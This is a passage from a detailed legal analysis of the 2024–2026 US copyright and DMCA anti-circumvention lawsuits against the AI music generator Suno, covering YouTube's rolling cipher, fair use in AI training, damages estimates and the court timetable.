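An appeals court may settle the question for New York before Hellerstein returns to it. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled against Yout in 2022, and Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Connecticut and New York. At a hearing on 5 February 2024, the appeal judges questioned whether YouTube had protective measures at all. The appeal was still pending when Hellerstein ruled, more than two years later. Suno and Udio had filed a joint brief in the appeal, *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025), formally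 in support of neither party. A Second Circuit decision would not bind Saylor, who sits in Massachusetts, but he would presumably read it with care.

### Saylor's order of 18 August

Saylor analyzed the law in more detail than Hellerstein. The labels needed his permission to add the claim to their existing lawsuit, and Suno argued that adding it would be futile because the claim was bound to fail. Neither the Supreme Court nor the appeals court above him had interpreted this part of Section 1201, so he drew three principles from other courts' decisions.

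*An access control does not have to keep everyone out.* In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), VidAngel ripped films from encrypted discs and argued in its defense that it could lawfully have played the same discs in a licensed player. The appeals court replied that permission to decrypt a film with a licensed player did not extend to decrypting it by other means.

*A measure does not control access if there is an open route around it.* This is the Lexmark rule, which Saylor also found in two later cases. In one, buyers of the game World of Warcraft could reach its code, graphics and sounds on their own computers without logging in to the protected server. In the other, a company guarded a database of drilling data with a USB key, but anyone could open the database with a free program that did not check for the key.

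*Using the approved process without permission is not circumvention.* A New York court applied this principle in 2004 to a company that entered a rival's website with somebody else's password. The company had no right to use the password, but it entered it in the normal way instead of bypassing the login.

Saylor then ruled that Suno's main argument did not stop the claim. He wrote that free viewing did not prove that the cipher fails to control access, because the answer depends on the process YouTube uses to play a video. The labels had not explained that process, but he thought it reasonable to infer that the player must decrypt the file's address. He added that, on Suno's reasoning, the encryption on film discs would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc, because anyone could then watch the films at no extra cost.

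He distinguished Lexmark because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings other than through YouTube's player. Yout alleged that a person can download a video with only the Chrome browser, but that probably doesn't help Suno, because Chrome still has to run YouTube's script to find the file. The user therefore doesn't avoid the cipher in the way that the owner of a Lexmark printer could avoid the cartridge check.

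The password case is more promising for Suno. If EFF is right that YT-DLP follows the instructions YouTube sends to every visitor, the tool may be getting past the access control with what amounts to a password that YouTube supplied. Saylor left this possibility open until there is a factual record on how the tools work.

The labels can respond by citing the case against VidAngel, which made a similar argument and lost because only authorised players received the keys to the discs. They might argue that YouTube likewise issues its instructions for use in its own player. But the makers of DVD players got their keys under licence, whereas YouTube sends its script to any program that requests the page. A court could reasonably decide either way, and it needs evidence from people who know how YouTube's servers handle requests from YT-DLP.

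Saylor allowed the claim into the case but did not find that Suno broke the law. He is now unlikely to accept Suno's simplest argument, that the claim fails just because YouTube videos are free to watch.

### The Justice ruling and other AI cases

Saylor ruled on the country singer Tony Justice's proposed class action against Suno two days later, on 20 August (MLex, *Suno narrows AI music claims in US*, 2026). Suno again argued that the plaintiffs had not described an access control. Saylor adopted his reasoning from the labels' case and let the Section 1201 claim proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026).

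The Justice order shows that the reasoning extends beyond the major labels, but it isn't independent support for that reasoning because the same judge wrote both orders. YouTube doesn't use the cipher on every video, so independent musicians may also have to prove that YouTube applied it to theirs, which is easier for the labels to prove about their own videos.

Other federal judges have allowed similar lawsuits over AI companies' use of YouTube videos:

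- On 19 August Judge Andre Birotte let a suit against Snap go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- On 2 October Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley did the same in a case against ByteDance, which MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) covered. She found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
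- On 9 October Judge Richard Seeborg allowed a case against Apple, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported.
- A New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against the video company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

These cases are weaker evidence of a trend than their number suggests. They are not fully independent, since Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channels, is a plaintiff in the Snap, ByteDance and Apple cases. The rulings also came early, before the companies had to produce evidence. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* notes that courts accepting rolling-cipher allegations have left the final decision for later.

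The January ruling that McCarthy criticised came in *Cordova v. Huneault*, in which one YouTuber sued another over clips ripped for reaction videos. The case did not involve AI. Judge Virginia DeMarchi found it enough that the plaintiff had alleged measures to prevent "unauthorized downloading" that effectively control access, as quoted in Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). In the quoted sentence, she treated a measure against downloading as an access control, a step Suno disputes.

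No reported ruling in an AI case clearly holds the other way on the rolling cipher. Judges have been less receptive to claims about some other measures. In December 2025 a New York judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that the owner asks scrapers to avoid. The ruling doesn't help Suno much, because a scraper can ignore that request and still load the page, while YouTube's cipher stops it from getting the file without the right signature.

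### Why fair use may not help

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and getting past an access control is a separate violation. On the labels' reading, Section 1201 treats getting past an access control roughly like breaking into a bookshop to photocopy one page for a review. The copying may be fair, but the break-in is still illegal.

In support, UMG Recordings cited *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which an appeals court in Washington wrote that fair use has never guaranteed access by the user's "preferred technique". The quotation fits well, but the case was a constitutional challenge to the statute, not a dispute over a fair use defence, and the decision doesn't bind Saylor.

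Suno could argue that fair use defeats this claim. Section 1201 preserves defences to copyright infringement, including fair use, although courts have mostly applied them only to infringement claims. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit ruled that an owner must show a reasonable connection between the circumvention and infringement. If Saylor followed that decision and also found that the training was fair use, the claim could fail. The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement in the World of Warcraft case, and the appeals court above Saylor has not chosen between the two positions.

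Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing access controls. The existing exemptions for text and data mining cover academic researchers studying books and films, so they do not apply to a company training a commercial music generator.

The downloading also matters to Suno's fair use defence. In a case against Anthropic, a judge accepted that training on books was fair use but did not excuse the company's reliance on pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains that the labels want to show that Suno also started with unlawful copies. A ruling that Suno broke Section 1201 would help them.

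### Damages of up to $2,500 per act

The DMCA allows statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, against a maximum of $150,000 for each work in a case of wilful infringement. The labels are asking for the maximum of both. If a court counts one act per recording, the circumvention claim is worth at most one-sixtieth as much:

| Lawsuit | Recordings | Maximum for circumvention | Maximum for wilful infringement |
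|---|---|---|---|
| First suit | 560 | $1.4 million | $84 million |
| Second suit | 60,202 | $150.5 million | $9.03 billion |

These are maximums, and they assume that every recording came from YouTube with the cipher in place. A judge can also reduce the award if Suno proves that it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law. Suno can at least argue this, because the law is unsettled.

At these sums, the circumvention damages in the first suit would be small for a company that raised more than $400 million in June. In the second suit, however, Suno could win on fair use, owe nothing for infringement, and still owe up to $150 million for circumvention. The labels are also asking for an order to stop Suno from circumventing YouTube's protections, which might matter more than the damages if Suno still needs new recordings.

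The labels would want to count every download as a separate act of circumvention, while Suno could argue that using one program to collect a large batch of songs involved fewer acts. An owner normally has to register a US work before suing for infringement, but courts have generally not required registration for a circumvention claim. This could make Section 1201 especially attractive to independent musicians who never registered their songs.

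### What the leak adds to this claim

The leak supports the parts of the claim that Suno disputes least. The note recording 2,013,545 clips is evidence of bulk downloading, and it gives the public a number to go with Suno's admission about YouTube. At one act of circumvention per clip, damages would total between about $403 million and $5.03 billion, but only if one lawsuit covered the owners of every clip and all of them won.

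The dates in the files could also matter, because copyright claims normally expire after three years and Suno has pleaded this defence in the second suit. 404 Media dated the code to 2023 and 2024, so some of the downloading may have happened more than three years before the labels filed that suit. But many courts count the three years from when the owner discovers the violation, and Suno did not tell the labels about the YouTube downloads until May 2025.

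None of this settles whether the cipher controls access, because the evidence for that is in YouTube's player and servers and in YT-DLP's code, which has always been public. Suno's notes about how many clips it collected don't show whether YouTube issued YT-DLP a key. In an account of the facts in Germany, Simmons & Simmons describe Suno's stream ripping as circumvention of the cipher and list it among largely undisputed facts. That doesn't settle the question either, because Saylor has to apply the American definitions.

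The proxies revealed in the leak could support a different theory, that Suno got past YouTube's limits on requests from a single address. The labels left room for this in their complaint by accusing Suno of circumventing the cipher "and any other technological measures". They would have to show that YouTube had such limits, that Suno used Bright Data to get past them, and that the limits count as access controls.

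The law on that last point is unsettled. Reddit's claims over Google's anti-scraping system survived, but a judge dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi in July 2026, with permission to refile, as Masnick and Dark Helmet report. Suno could also argue that a limit on the number of requests doesn't control access to any particular song, since each IP address can still play it. The labels would reply that Suno spread its requests over many IP addresses because YouTube would have blocked it from taking that many songs through one.

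## Whether training on the recordings is fair use

Suno's main defence to the labels' infringement claims is fair use, and no court has ruled on it yet. The motions that could settle it are not due until June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

Suno has to prove this defence. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
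2. The nature of the copyrighted work.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part is.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges consider all four factors together and can give one much more weight than another. Purpose and market effect usually matter most.

### The purpose of the copying

A defendant does better on the first factor if its use is "transformative", meaning it gives the copied work a new purpose or character. Suno says it showed its program millions of recordings to derive statistical insights. According to PayAuthors, it argues that if it copied anything, it did so behind the scenes to create something new. *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is good precedent for this kind of argument. In that case, an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for a search engine that showed readers only short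 snippets.

UMG Recordings replied that the only reason to feed recordings to Suno's models is "to spit out new, competing music files". People listen to a Suno song for the same reasons they listen to a record. The labels rely on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court said that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is likely to fail on this factor. Suno advertised "radio-quality music" and lets subscribers use the songs they generate commercially.

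The labels also say Suno's revenue is directly proportional to the number of songs it generates. This is a little exaggerated, since a subscriber pays the same $8 a month whether they generate ten songs or 500. But Suno is plainly a commercial business, so the exaggeration makes little difference.

The dispute is about whether a judge should compare the original recordings with the training itself or with the music Suno produces. Training analyzes songs statistically, which is very different from listening to them for pleasure, but Suno does it to sell people music. The Google case helps Suno less than it first appears to, because Google's search engine helped people find books, while Suno gives them other music to play.

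### The nature of the works and the amount copied

The second factor favours the labels, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones and recorded music is highly creative. Suno can say little against this, but judges rarely give the factor much weight. It favoured the writers who sued Anthropic and Meta in California over AI training, but the judges still ruled that the training was fair use.

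On the third factor, UMG Recordings argued that Suno copied whole songs. The leaked figures support this for YouTube Music, where the clips seem to be complete songs. If Suno took 30-second previews from Deezer, it copied only about 15% of a typical song there, although a preview can easily include the chorus.

Suno can answer that its model needed complete songs to learn how songs develop, and that the public never received the copies. Google also copied whole books and won, because readers saw so little of them. Suno's argument depends on its models rarely reproducing the recordings they trained on. The labels have reserved the right to sue over the generated songs too if discovery shows that those songs contain pieces of their recordings. Such evidence would weaken Suno's arguments about both the purpose of the copying and the amount copied.

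### The effect on the market

The labels say Suno threatens several of their sources of income. Listeners may play AI songs instead of the labels' recordings. An advertiser who would have licensed a famous recording may generate an imitation, which costs a subscriber who uses the full monthly allowance 1.2 to 1.6 cents. And AI companies have no reason to buy training licences if they can take the music for free.

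One of Suno's investors has provided some evidence for the first of these. C.C. Gong of the venture firm Menlo Ventures wrote in February 2026 that she had "personally shifted most of my listening to Suno". She later deleted the post, Tangermann reported in *Lead Investor in Music Generation App Suno Deletes Tweet*. The post is embarrassing for Suno, which argues that its music doesn't compete with the labels'. But Gong had a financial reason to praise the product, and her habits reveal little about those of 100 million other people. Listening data from Suno's users would be much better evidence, and the labels can ask for it in discovery.

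### Market dilution

Courts have traditionally asked whether a defendant's product replaces a particular work, as a pirated copy of an album does. Market dilution is the broader idea that a large number of new works can reduce what existing works earn by competing for the same audience, even if none of the new works copies an old one.

Music streaming is a good test of this because services generally divide a pool of money according to each owner's share of plays. Suppose a service pays out $1 million for 250 million plays in a month. A label whose recordings account for 25 million of those plays gets $100,000. The table shows what happens when AI songs arrive, assuming the pool stays the same size.

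| What listeners do | Label's plays | Total plays | Label's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| They play no AI songs | 25 million | 250 million | $100,000 |
| They replace a tenth of all their listening with AI songs | 22.5 million | 250 million | $90,000 |
| They play 25 million AI songs on top of their usual listening | 25 million | 275 million | $90,909 |
| They ignore ten million newly uploaded AI songs | 25 million | 250 million | $100,000 |

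In the third row, the label loses 9% of its income even though nobody has stopped listening to its music. That loss would disappear if the AI songs attracted enough new subscribers to increase the pool by 10%. In the last row there is no loss, so the number of songs Suno generates is poor evidence of harm on its own. Most of them may never reach a streaming service. The labels say some Suno tracks have passed 5 million streams, which would earn $20,000 per track at the rate in this example.

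The labels would also have to show that the copying caused the loss. Suppose Suno took 10% of all listening, but a rival generator trained only on licensed music would have taken 8% in its place. The label's income would have fallen from $100,000 to $92,000 anyway, so only $2,000 of its $10,000 loss comes from Suno's use of unlicensed recordings. This argument will become easier for Suno to make as generators trained on licensed music improve.

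Suno's second objection is specific to sound recordings, which the law lets anyone imitate. A thousand cover bands could dilute the market in the same way, and the labels couldn't stop them. Suno can argue that the labels want to use the fourth factor to block competition that Congress chose to allow. PayAuthors reports that Suno has also pleaded copyright misuse, alleging that the labels are trying to extend a monopoly over music.

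The labels' best reply is that cover bands don't need fair use because they don't copy the recordings. Suno did copy them, and the fourth factor is the effect of that use on the market. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but oddly, it means the same song could count as lawful competition if a band made it and as market harm if Suno did.

The US Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. The report does not bind judges. In a case about legal research software, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others later urged a federal appeals court to recognise dilution as a harm.

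### What courts have decided about AI training

Judges disagree about dilution and many other issues in these cases. The table compares three disputes in which courts ruled on fair use in 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Ruling on training | Lost fees for training licences | Competition from the AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025) | Fair use | Did not count | Did not count |
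| *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025) | Fair use, on the evidence these authors presented | Did not count | Could count, but the authors lacked evidence |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025, affirmed September 2026) | Not fair use | Counted | Counted, because Ross was a direct competitor |

In *Bartz*, authors sued Anthropic for training its chatbot Claude on their books. Judge William Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative because Claude's output did not resemble the books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. The authors also complained that AI would produce a mass of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools create future competitors for authors by teaching children to write well.

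Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later but disagreed strongly with that comparison, because a school trains one writer at a time, whereas an AI model lets one person produce an enormous number of works with very little effort. He thought the resulting market dilution would often defeat fair use. Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had barely developed this argument and had no useful evidence for it. Chhabria limited the ruling to those authors.

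Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno cites both cases as rulings that AI training is transformative. Both did find this, but *Kadrey* is a risky precedent for Suno because a judge could follow Chhabria's reasoning and still rule against the company. Universal and Sony have far more money than the thirteen authors who sued in *Kadrey* and have had two years of discovery, so they should be able to produce the evidence those authors lacked.

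Chhabria also suggested that AI novels would probably not reduce sales of Agatha Christie's books much, but could stop the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. That reasoning could hurt the labels, because many of the recordings they chose for their first lawsuit are famous, such as "Johnny B. Goode". People who want to hear Chuck Berry are unlikely to accept a substitute. Unknown musicians may therefore have a better dilution argument than the labels, which have the resources to make one in court.

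#### The Ross ruling

The start-up Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Ross trained it on about 25,000 legal memos. The people who wrote the memos had copied many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law in judges' opinions. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, reversed much of his own earlier decision in the case and ruled that copying 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use.

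Bibas found that two fair use factors, purpose and market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount used favoured Ross, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The amount favoured Ross because its users never saw the headnotes. Bibas gave more weight to purpose and market effect than to the other two factors.

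The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for a highly similar purpose.

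Ross's loss is a problem for Suno's argument about a hidden back-end process. Like Suno, Ross could have said that it used the headnotes only behind the scenes to build a new product, since its customers received passages from judges' opinions, which anyone is free to copy.

Suno's best response is that Ross's software only retrieved existing text, while Suno makes new songs. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court emphasised that Ross's system "cannot generate original expression". But generating new music could also count against Suno, because it makes Suno's product a more direct rival to the recordings.

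In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), a lawyer for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, took the ruling as a warning to companies like Suno. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that favours wider access to published work, called it a disservice to fair use. The law professor Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had already criticised Bibas for confusing the first factor with the fourth. If a product's success in the market also determines its purpose, competing with the copyright owner counts against a defendant under both factors.

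None of these decisions binds Judge Saylor. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* come from a trial court in California, and the Third Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in Massachusetts.

### Whether it matters how Suno got the recordings

Anthropic won on training but agreed to pay $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained many of the books. It had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Alsup considered these downloads separately from the training because Anthropic had kept the books in a permanent library for general use, including books it might never train on. He ruled that building this library from pirated copies was not fair use, but he allowed Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought.

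Mills reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It works out to about $3,100 per book for roughly 480,000 books. At the same rate, Suno would owe about $1.7 million for the 560 recordings in the labels' first lawsuit and $187 million for the 60,202 in the second. The total for all 2,013,545 clips in the leaked YouTube Music note would be $6.2 billion. These figures only give a sense of scale, because a settlement sets no legal precedent and a song isn't necessarily worth as much as a book.

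Other judges might consider the downloading and the training together. Meta had also used pirate libraries, but Chhabria treated its downloads as a step towards training and judged them largely by that purpose. Under his approach, Suno's downloads from YouTube would probably be fair use if the training was.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether a defendant's bad faith weighs against fair use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Court counted a magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs against the magazine. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), it expressed doubt that bad faith is relevant to fair use. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted...* (2026), Thomson Reuters argued that Ross acted in bad faith by getting Westlaw's content through another company after Thomson Reuters had refused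 it a licence. The labels say Suno never asked for permission, and don't claim to have refused it a licence.

#### Comparing YouTube with a pirate library

Suno's downloading resembles Anthropic's in some important ways. Both companies took copyrighted works in bulk, without paying, to build a commercial product, and both could have bought many of those works instead. At 99 cents a song, two million downloads would have cost Suno about $2 million, and it raised $125 million in 2024. Online music stores normally limit their downloads to personal use, but CDs don't come with such terms. A company that bought and copied CDs would be in much the same position as Anthropic was when it bought and scanned print books.

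The comparison is weaker here because pirate libraries had no right to offer the books, whereas Universal and Sony uploaded their own recordings to YouTube and invited the public to play them for free. Suno was allowed to listen to those, so the complaint is only that it kept copies. YouTube also has many unofficial uploads, which are closer to the pirated books. If Saylor decides that Suno violated Section 1201 by getting past YouTube's cipher, the downloads will look much more like Anthropic's.

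Alsup's reasoning about the library could also apply to recordings that Suno downloaded but never used for training. The labels allege that only "a portion" of what Suno collected became its training set, and the filtering mentioned in the leaked code and in Suno's California notice supports this a little. Suno can't defend copying a rejected recording by pointing to what a model learned from it. But it could argue that any developer has to collect more than it uses, and that sorting the material is part of training. Its position would be stronger if it deleted the rejected files promptly than if it kept them in case they became useful, but it isn't publicly known which it did.

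A court could therefore find that Suno's training was fair use and still make the company pay for some of the copies. This would be expensive, since the labels can claim damages for each recording they prove Suno copied unlawfully.

### The licensing market for training music

The leak is relevant to the fourth factor because it names Pond5 and Jamendo, which license music as a business. At least one AI developer, Meta, had already paid for this kind of music. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet et al., 2023) reports that Meta trained its music generator, MusicGen, on 20,000 hours of licensed music, including about 365,000 instrumental tracks from Pond5. The paper came out in June 2023, a month before Suno opened its trial version. The leaked list has 62,117 hours under Pond5's name, about three times the total Meta used from all its sources. If Suno didn't have a licence for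 that audio, it would struggle to argue that no licence was available.

It is less clear that a lost training fee should count as market harm. The argument can be circular, because a copyright owner loses a fee whenever someone uses a work without paying, and fair use is meant to identify when no fee is due. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training licences, but the Third Circuit counted them in the Ross case. According to Mills, the court found that the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text was "rapidly developing", although Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to others.

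Montgomery-Reeves based the Third Circuit's decision mainly on direct competition and similar purpose, so Mills's headline goes too far in suggesting that fair use fails wherever a licensing market exists. But if Saylor accepts the Third Circuit's view of licensing markets, the labels will have stronger evidence than Thomson Reuters had. Warner has licensed its music to Suno, and Universal and Warner signed deals with Udio in late 2025.

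Suno could point out that it collected the recordings in the leaked list before those agreements were made. The labels can answer that the statute protects potential markets as well as existing ones. Suno could also argue that the deals settled lawsuits, so their terms partly reflect the cost of going to court and are not good evidence of what AI companies would pay voluntarily. That objection doesn't apply to Meta's use of Pond5, which was not part of a settlement.

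However, the fourth factor concerns the market for the plaintiff's own works. A licence for instrumental stock music doesn't prove that Universal would have licensed its hits for training in 2023, or at what price. Deezer's presence on the list is even weaker evidence about this market, because Deezer pays labels for the right to stream their recordings, which normally doesn't include a right to sell them on for AI training.

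Composers of stock music have a stronger argument against fair use. A podcaster who needs two minutes of quiet piano usually doesn't care who plays it, so an AI track can easily replace one from Pond5. These composers may therefore be able to show both that they lost licence fees for training and that AI tracks directly replace their music. But each would first have to prove that Suno copied their own track, and the leaked list gives only the total hours for Pond5.

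## The American lawsuits before and after the leak

Record companies, publishers and musicians had filed at least five lawsuits against Suno in American courts when 404 Media published its article on 15 July 2026. By 6 November they had filed at least seven more, not counting the customers' suits over the breach. The leak shaped only some of these later suits, and the largest resulted from the labels' own inspection of Suno's data.

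The table lists the main cases as they stood in early December 2026. "Circumvention" means a claim under Section 1201.

| Plaintiff | Court | Filed | Works | Claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first suit (originally with Warner) | Massachusetts | 24 June 2024 | 560 recordings | Infringement, circumvention | Motions on fair use due 22 June 2027 |
| Tony Justice | Massachusetts | 2025 | Eight works, plus a proposed class | Infringement, circumvention | Circumvention claim survived on 20 August 2026 |
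| Jamendo | US federal court | 29 June 2026 | About 55,600 tracks | Commercial use of an academic dataset | Complaint filed |
| Round Hill Music | Northern California | 17 August 2026 | 500 compositions | Infringement, circumvention, removal of rights information | Round Hill dropped Bright Data on 19 October |
| Jason Isbell and others | Massachusetts | August 2026 | None | Publicity rights, biometric privacy | Plaintiffs amended the complaint on 24 November |
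| Gerencia 360 Music | Northern California | 31 August 2026 | 444 works | Infringement, circumvention | Gerencia dropped Bright Data on 19 October |
| Universal and Sony, second suit | Massachusetts | 18 September 2026 | 60,202 recordings | Infringement, circumvention | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October |
| Reservoir | Northern California | 21 October 2026 | 1,050 compositions | Infringement, circumvention, removal of rights information | Complaint filed |
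| Elvis Presley's estate and publishers | Northern California | 6 November 2026 | 859 compositions | As Reservoir, plus publicity rights | Complaint filed |
| Eight Mile Style (Eminem's songs) | Northern California | 6 November 2026 | 269 compositions | As Reservoir | Complaint filed |

### The bid to add 61,026 recordings

On 21 May 2026 Universal and Sony asked Judge Saylor to let them add 61,026 recordings to the 560 in their first suit. Their experts had used audio fingerprinting to find these recordings in Suno's training files, and the labels called them "only a small fraction" of the matches. Suno objected on 4 June, calling the request a standard tactic of big music companies, which it said sue over a few representative songs, spend years in discovery, and then multiply the list just before discovery closes. Music Business Worldwide reported that the labels had already argued in their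 request that Suno caused any delay by refusing to hand over its data.

Both sides were partly right. Suno had delayed the fingerprinting for much of 2025, but the experts finished it on 2 January 2026, and the labels then took four and a half months to check their ownership and file the request.

Sony had already lost a similar request in its case against Udio. On 29 June, Judge Hellerstein refused to let it add 30,442 recordings to the 333 still in that case. He wrote that adding so many works near the end of document discovery would "generate further disputes", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. He accepted that Sony could sue over all of them, but did not think it had to do so in that lawsuit. Suno sent Saylor the ruling three days later.

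Saylor refused the labels' request on 18 August for two main reasons, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. Adding so many works would have "obvious consequences of complexity and delay". A ruling on fair use would also probably settle the main issue in the case, and Suno was entitled to one in reasonable time. He added that the scale of the alleged infringement "is not a defense", and that the labels could bring a separate suit, which would probably come before him.

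On the same day, Saylor allowed the labels to add their claim about YouTube's rolling cipher. The two decisions are consistent, because the cipher claim adds one legal theory about recordings that were already in the case, while adding another 61,026 recordings could have led to a dispute over the ownership and registration of each one. Suno would surely have wanted discovery from the labels about the added recordings, even though the labels said they needed no more from Suno.

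### The second suit and the request to pause it

The labels followed Saylor's suggestion and filed a new complaint exactly one month later. It covers 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add, presumably because they dropped some after further checks. Nine Sony affiliates joined as plaintiffs. Sony likewise responded to its defeat in New York by suing separately, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

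This is by far the largest case against Suno, and the leak doesn't appear to have contributed to it. The labels say they identified the recordings after getting access to Suno's training data in discovery, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They quote Suno's 2024 answer about "tens of millions" of recordings, and cite a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of Deezer's new daily uploads in July 2026.

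The labels filed *UMG Recordings v. Suno, First Amended Complaint* (2026) in their first suit six weeks after 404 Media's article, but it doesn't mention the leak either. As evidence of the downloading from YouTube, the labels cite Suno's sworn answers and the datasets from ICMP, the music publishers' body. They don't mention 404 Media or Bright Data. They also sue ten unnamed "John Does", a term that covers anyone who helped Suno by "providing necessary tools and resources". A proxy company could fit that description, but the labels have not named one.

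Suno answered the second suit on 20 October. Besides fair use, it pleaded that it had a licence for some of the material, that some copying was too slight to count, that any infringement was innocent, and that some of the copyright registrations are invalid, PayAuthors reports. It also said that it doesn't know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings. Defendants often plead every available defence at this stage, so the long list is little evidence of Suno's confidence in any one of them. Resolving disputes like these is the sort of work that Saylor kept out of the first case.

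On 30 October Suno asked the judge to pause the second suit until he decides on fair use in the first. It argued that the two cases involve the same downloading, training and defences, so one ruling could settle most of both. It also said it was preserving the relevant data in the meantime. No ruling on the request had appeared by early December.

Saylor seems likely to grant it, since he wrote in August that he could pause a parallel case. The labels' best objection may be that the suits no longer match. The labels also accuse Suno of indirectly training its newest models on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026), and a ruling about the older models might not settle that claim.

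The order of the cases greatly affects bargaining. If Suno loses on fair use in the first, smaller case, the ruling will directly cover only 560 recordings, but it would probably also bind Suno in the second, larger one. If Suno wins, most of the larger case would probably fail too, though the circumvention claim might survive.

### When the first case might be decided

The timetable keeps moving. In December 2025 the two sides had until 14 August 2026 to file dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide a case or part of it without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025). By July 2026 the deadline was 9 April 2027. Saylor changed it again on 30 October. PayAuthors gives the current dates:

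- 20 November 2026: end of fact discovery on the circumvention claim.
- 28 January 2027: first expert reports.
- 22 June 2027: dispositive motions, including those on fair use.

No later change had appeared by early December. The fair use motions have been delayed ten months since the previous December, even without the extra recordings. Each side will also need time to answer the other's motion, so a ruling before autumn 2027 looks unlikely, and the losing side can appeal.

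The lawyers were still fighting over evidence in late October. Suno wanted testimony from Apple, which asked the court to cancel the demand. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026) reports Suno's argument that Apple's talks with the labels and its data on streaming fraud are relevant to market harm and to Suno's claim that the labels are misusing their copyrights. This evidence about how the music market works could matter more to the fair use ruling than anything in the leaked code, which only concerns what Suno collected.

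### What the $9 billion figure means

Headlines about these cases often use the highest possible damages. US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The table multiplies these amounts by the number of recordings in each of the three lists.

| Recordings | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
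|---|---|---|---|
| 560 (first suit) | $420,000 | $16.8 million | $84 million |
| 61,026 (the list Saylor refused) | $45.8 million | $1.83 billion | $9.15 billion |
| 60,202 (second suit) | $45.2 million | $1.81 billion | $9.03 billion |

The last two rows describe what is presumably much the same list, so they shouldn't be added together.

The highest figures are maximums. To win them, the labels would have to defeat Suno's fair use defence, since Suno owes nothing for infringement if its copying was fair use. They would also have to prove that they own every recording and that Suno infringed wilfully. Wilfulness is harder to prove when the law is unsettled, because a company that reasonably believes its copying is lawful generally isn't a wilful infringer. Even if the labels proved all of this, a jury could choose any amount in the range.

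Juries sometimes award large amounts. In 2019 a Virginia jury awarded the major music companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox over 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each. At that rate, damages in the labels' second suit would be about $6 billion. But an appeals court threw out the Cox award in 2024. Anthropic's settlement with authors, at about $3,100 a book, is a more useful guide to what a company might agree to pay.

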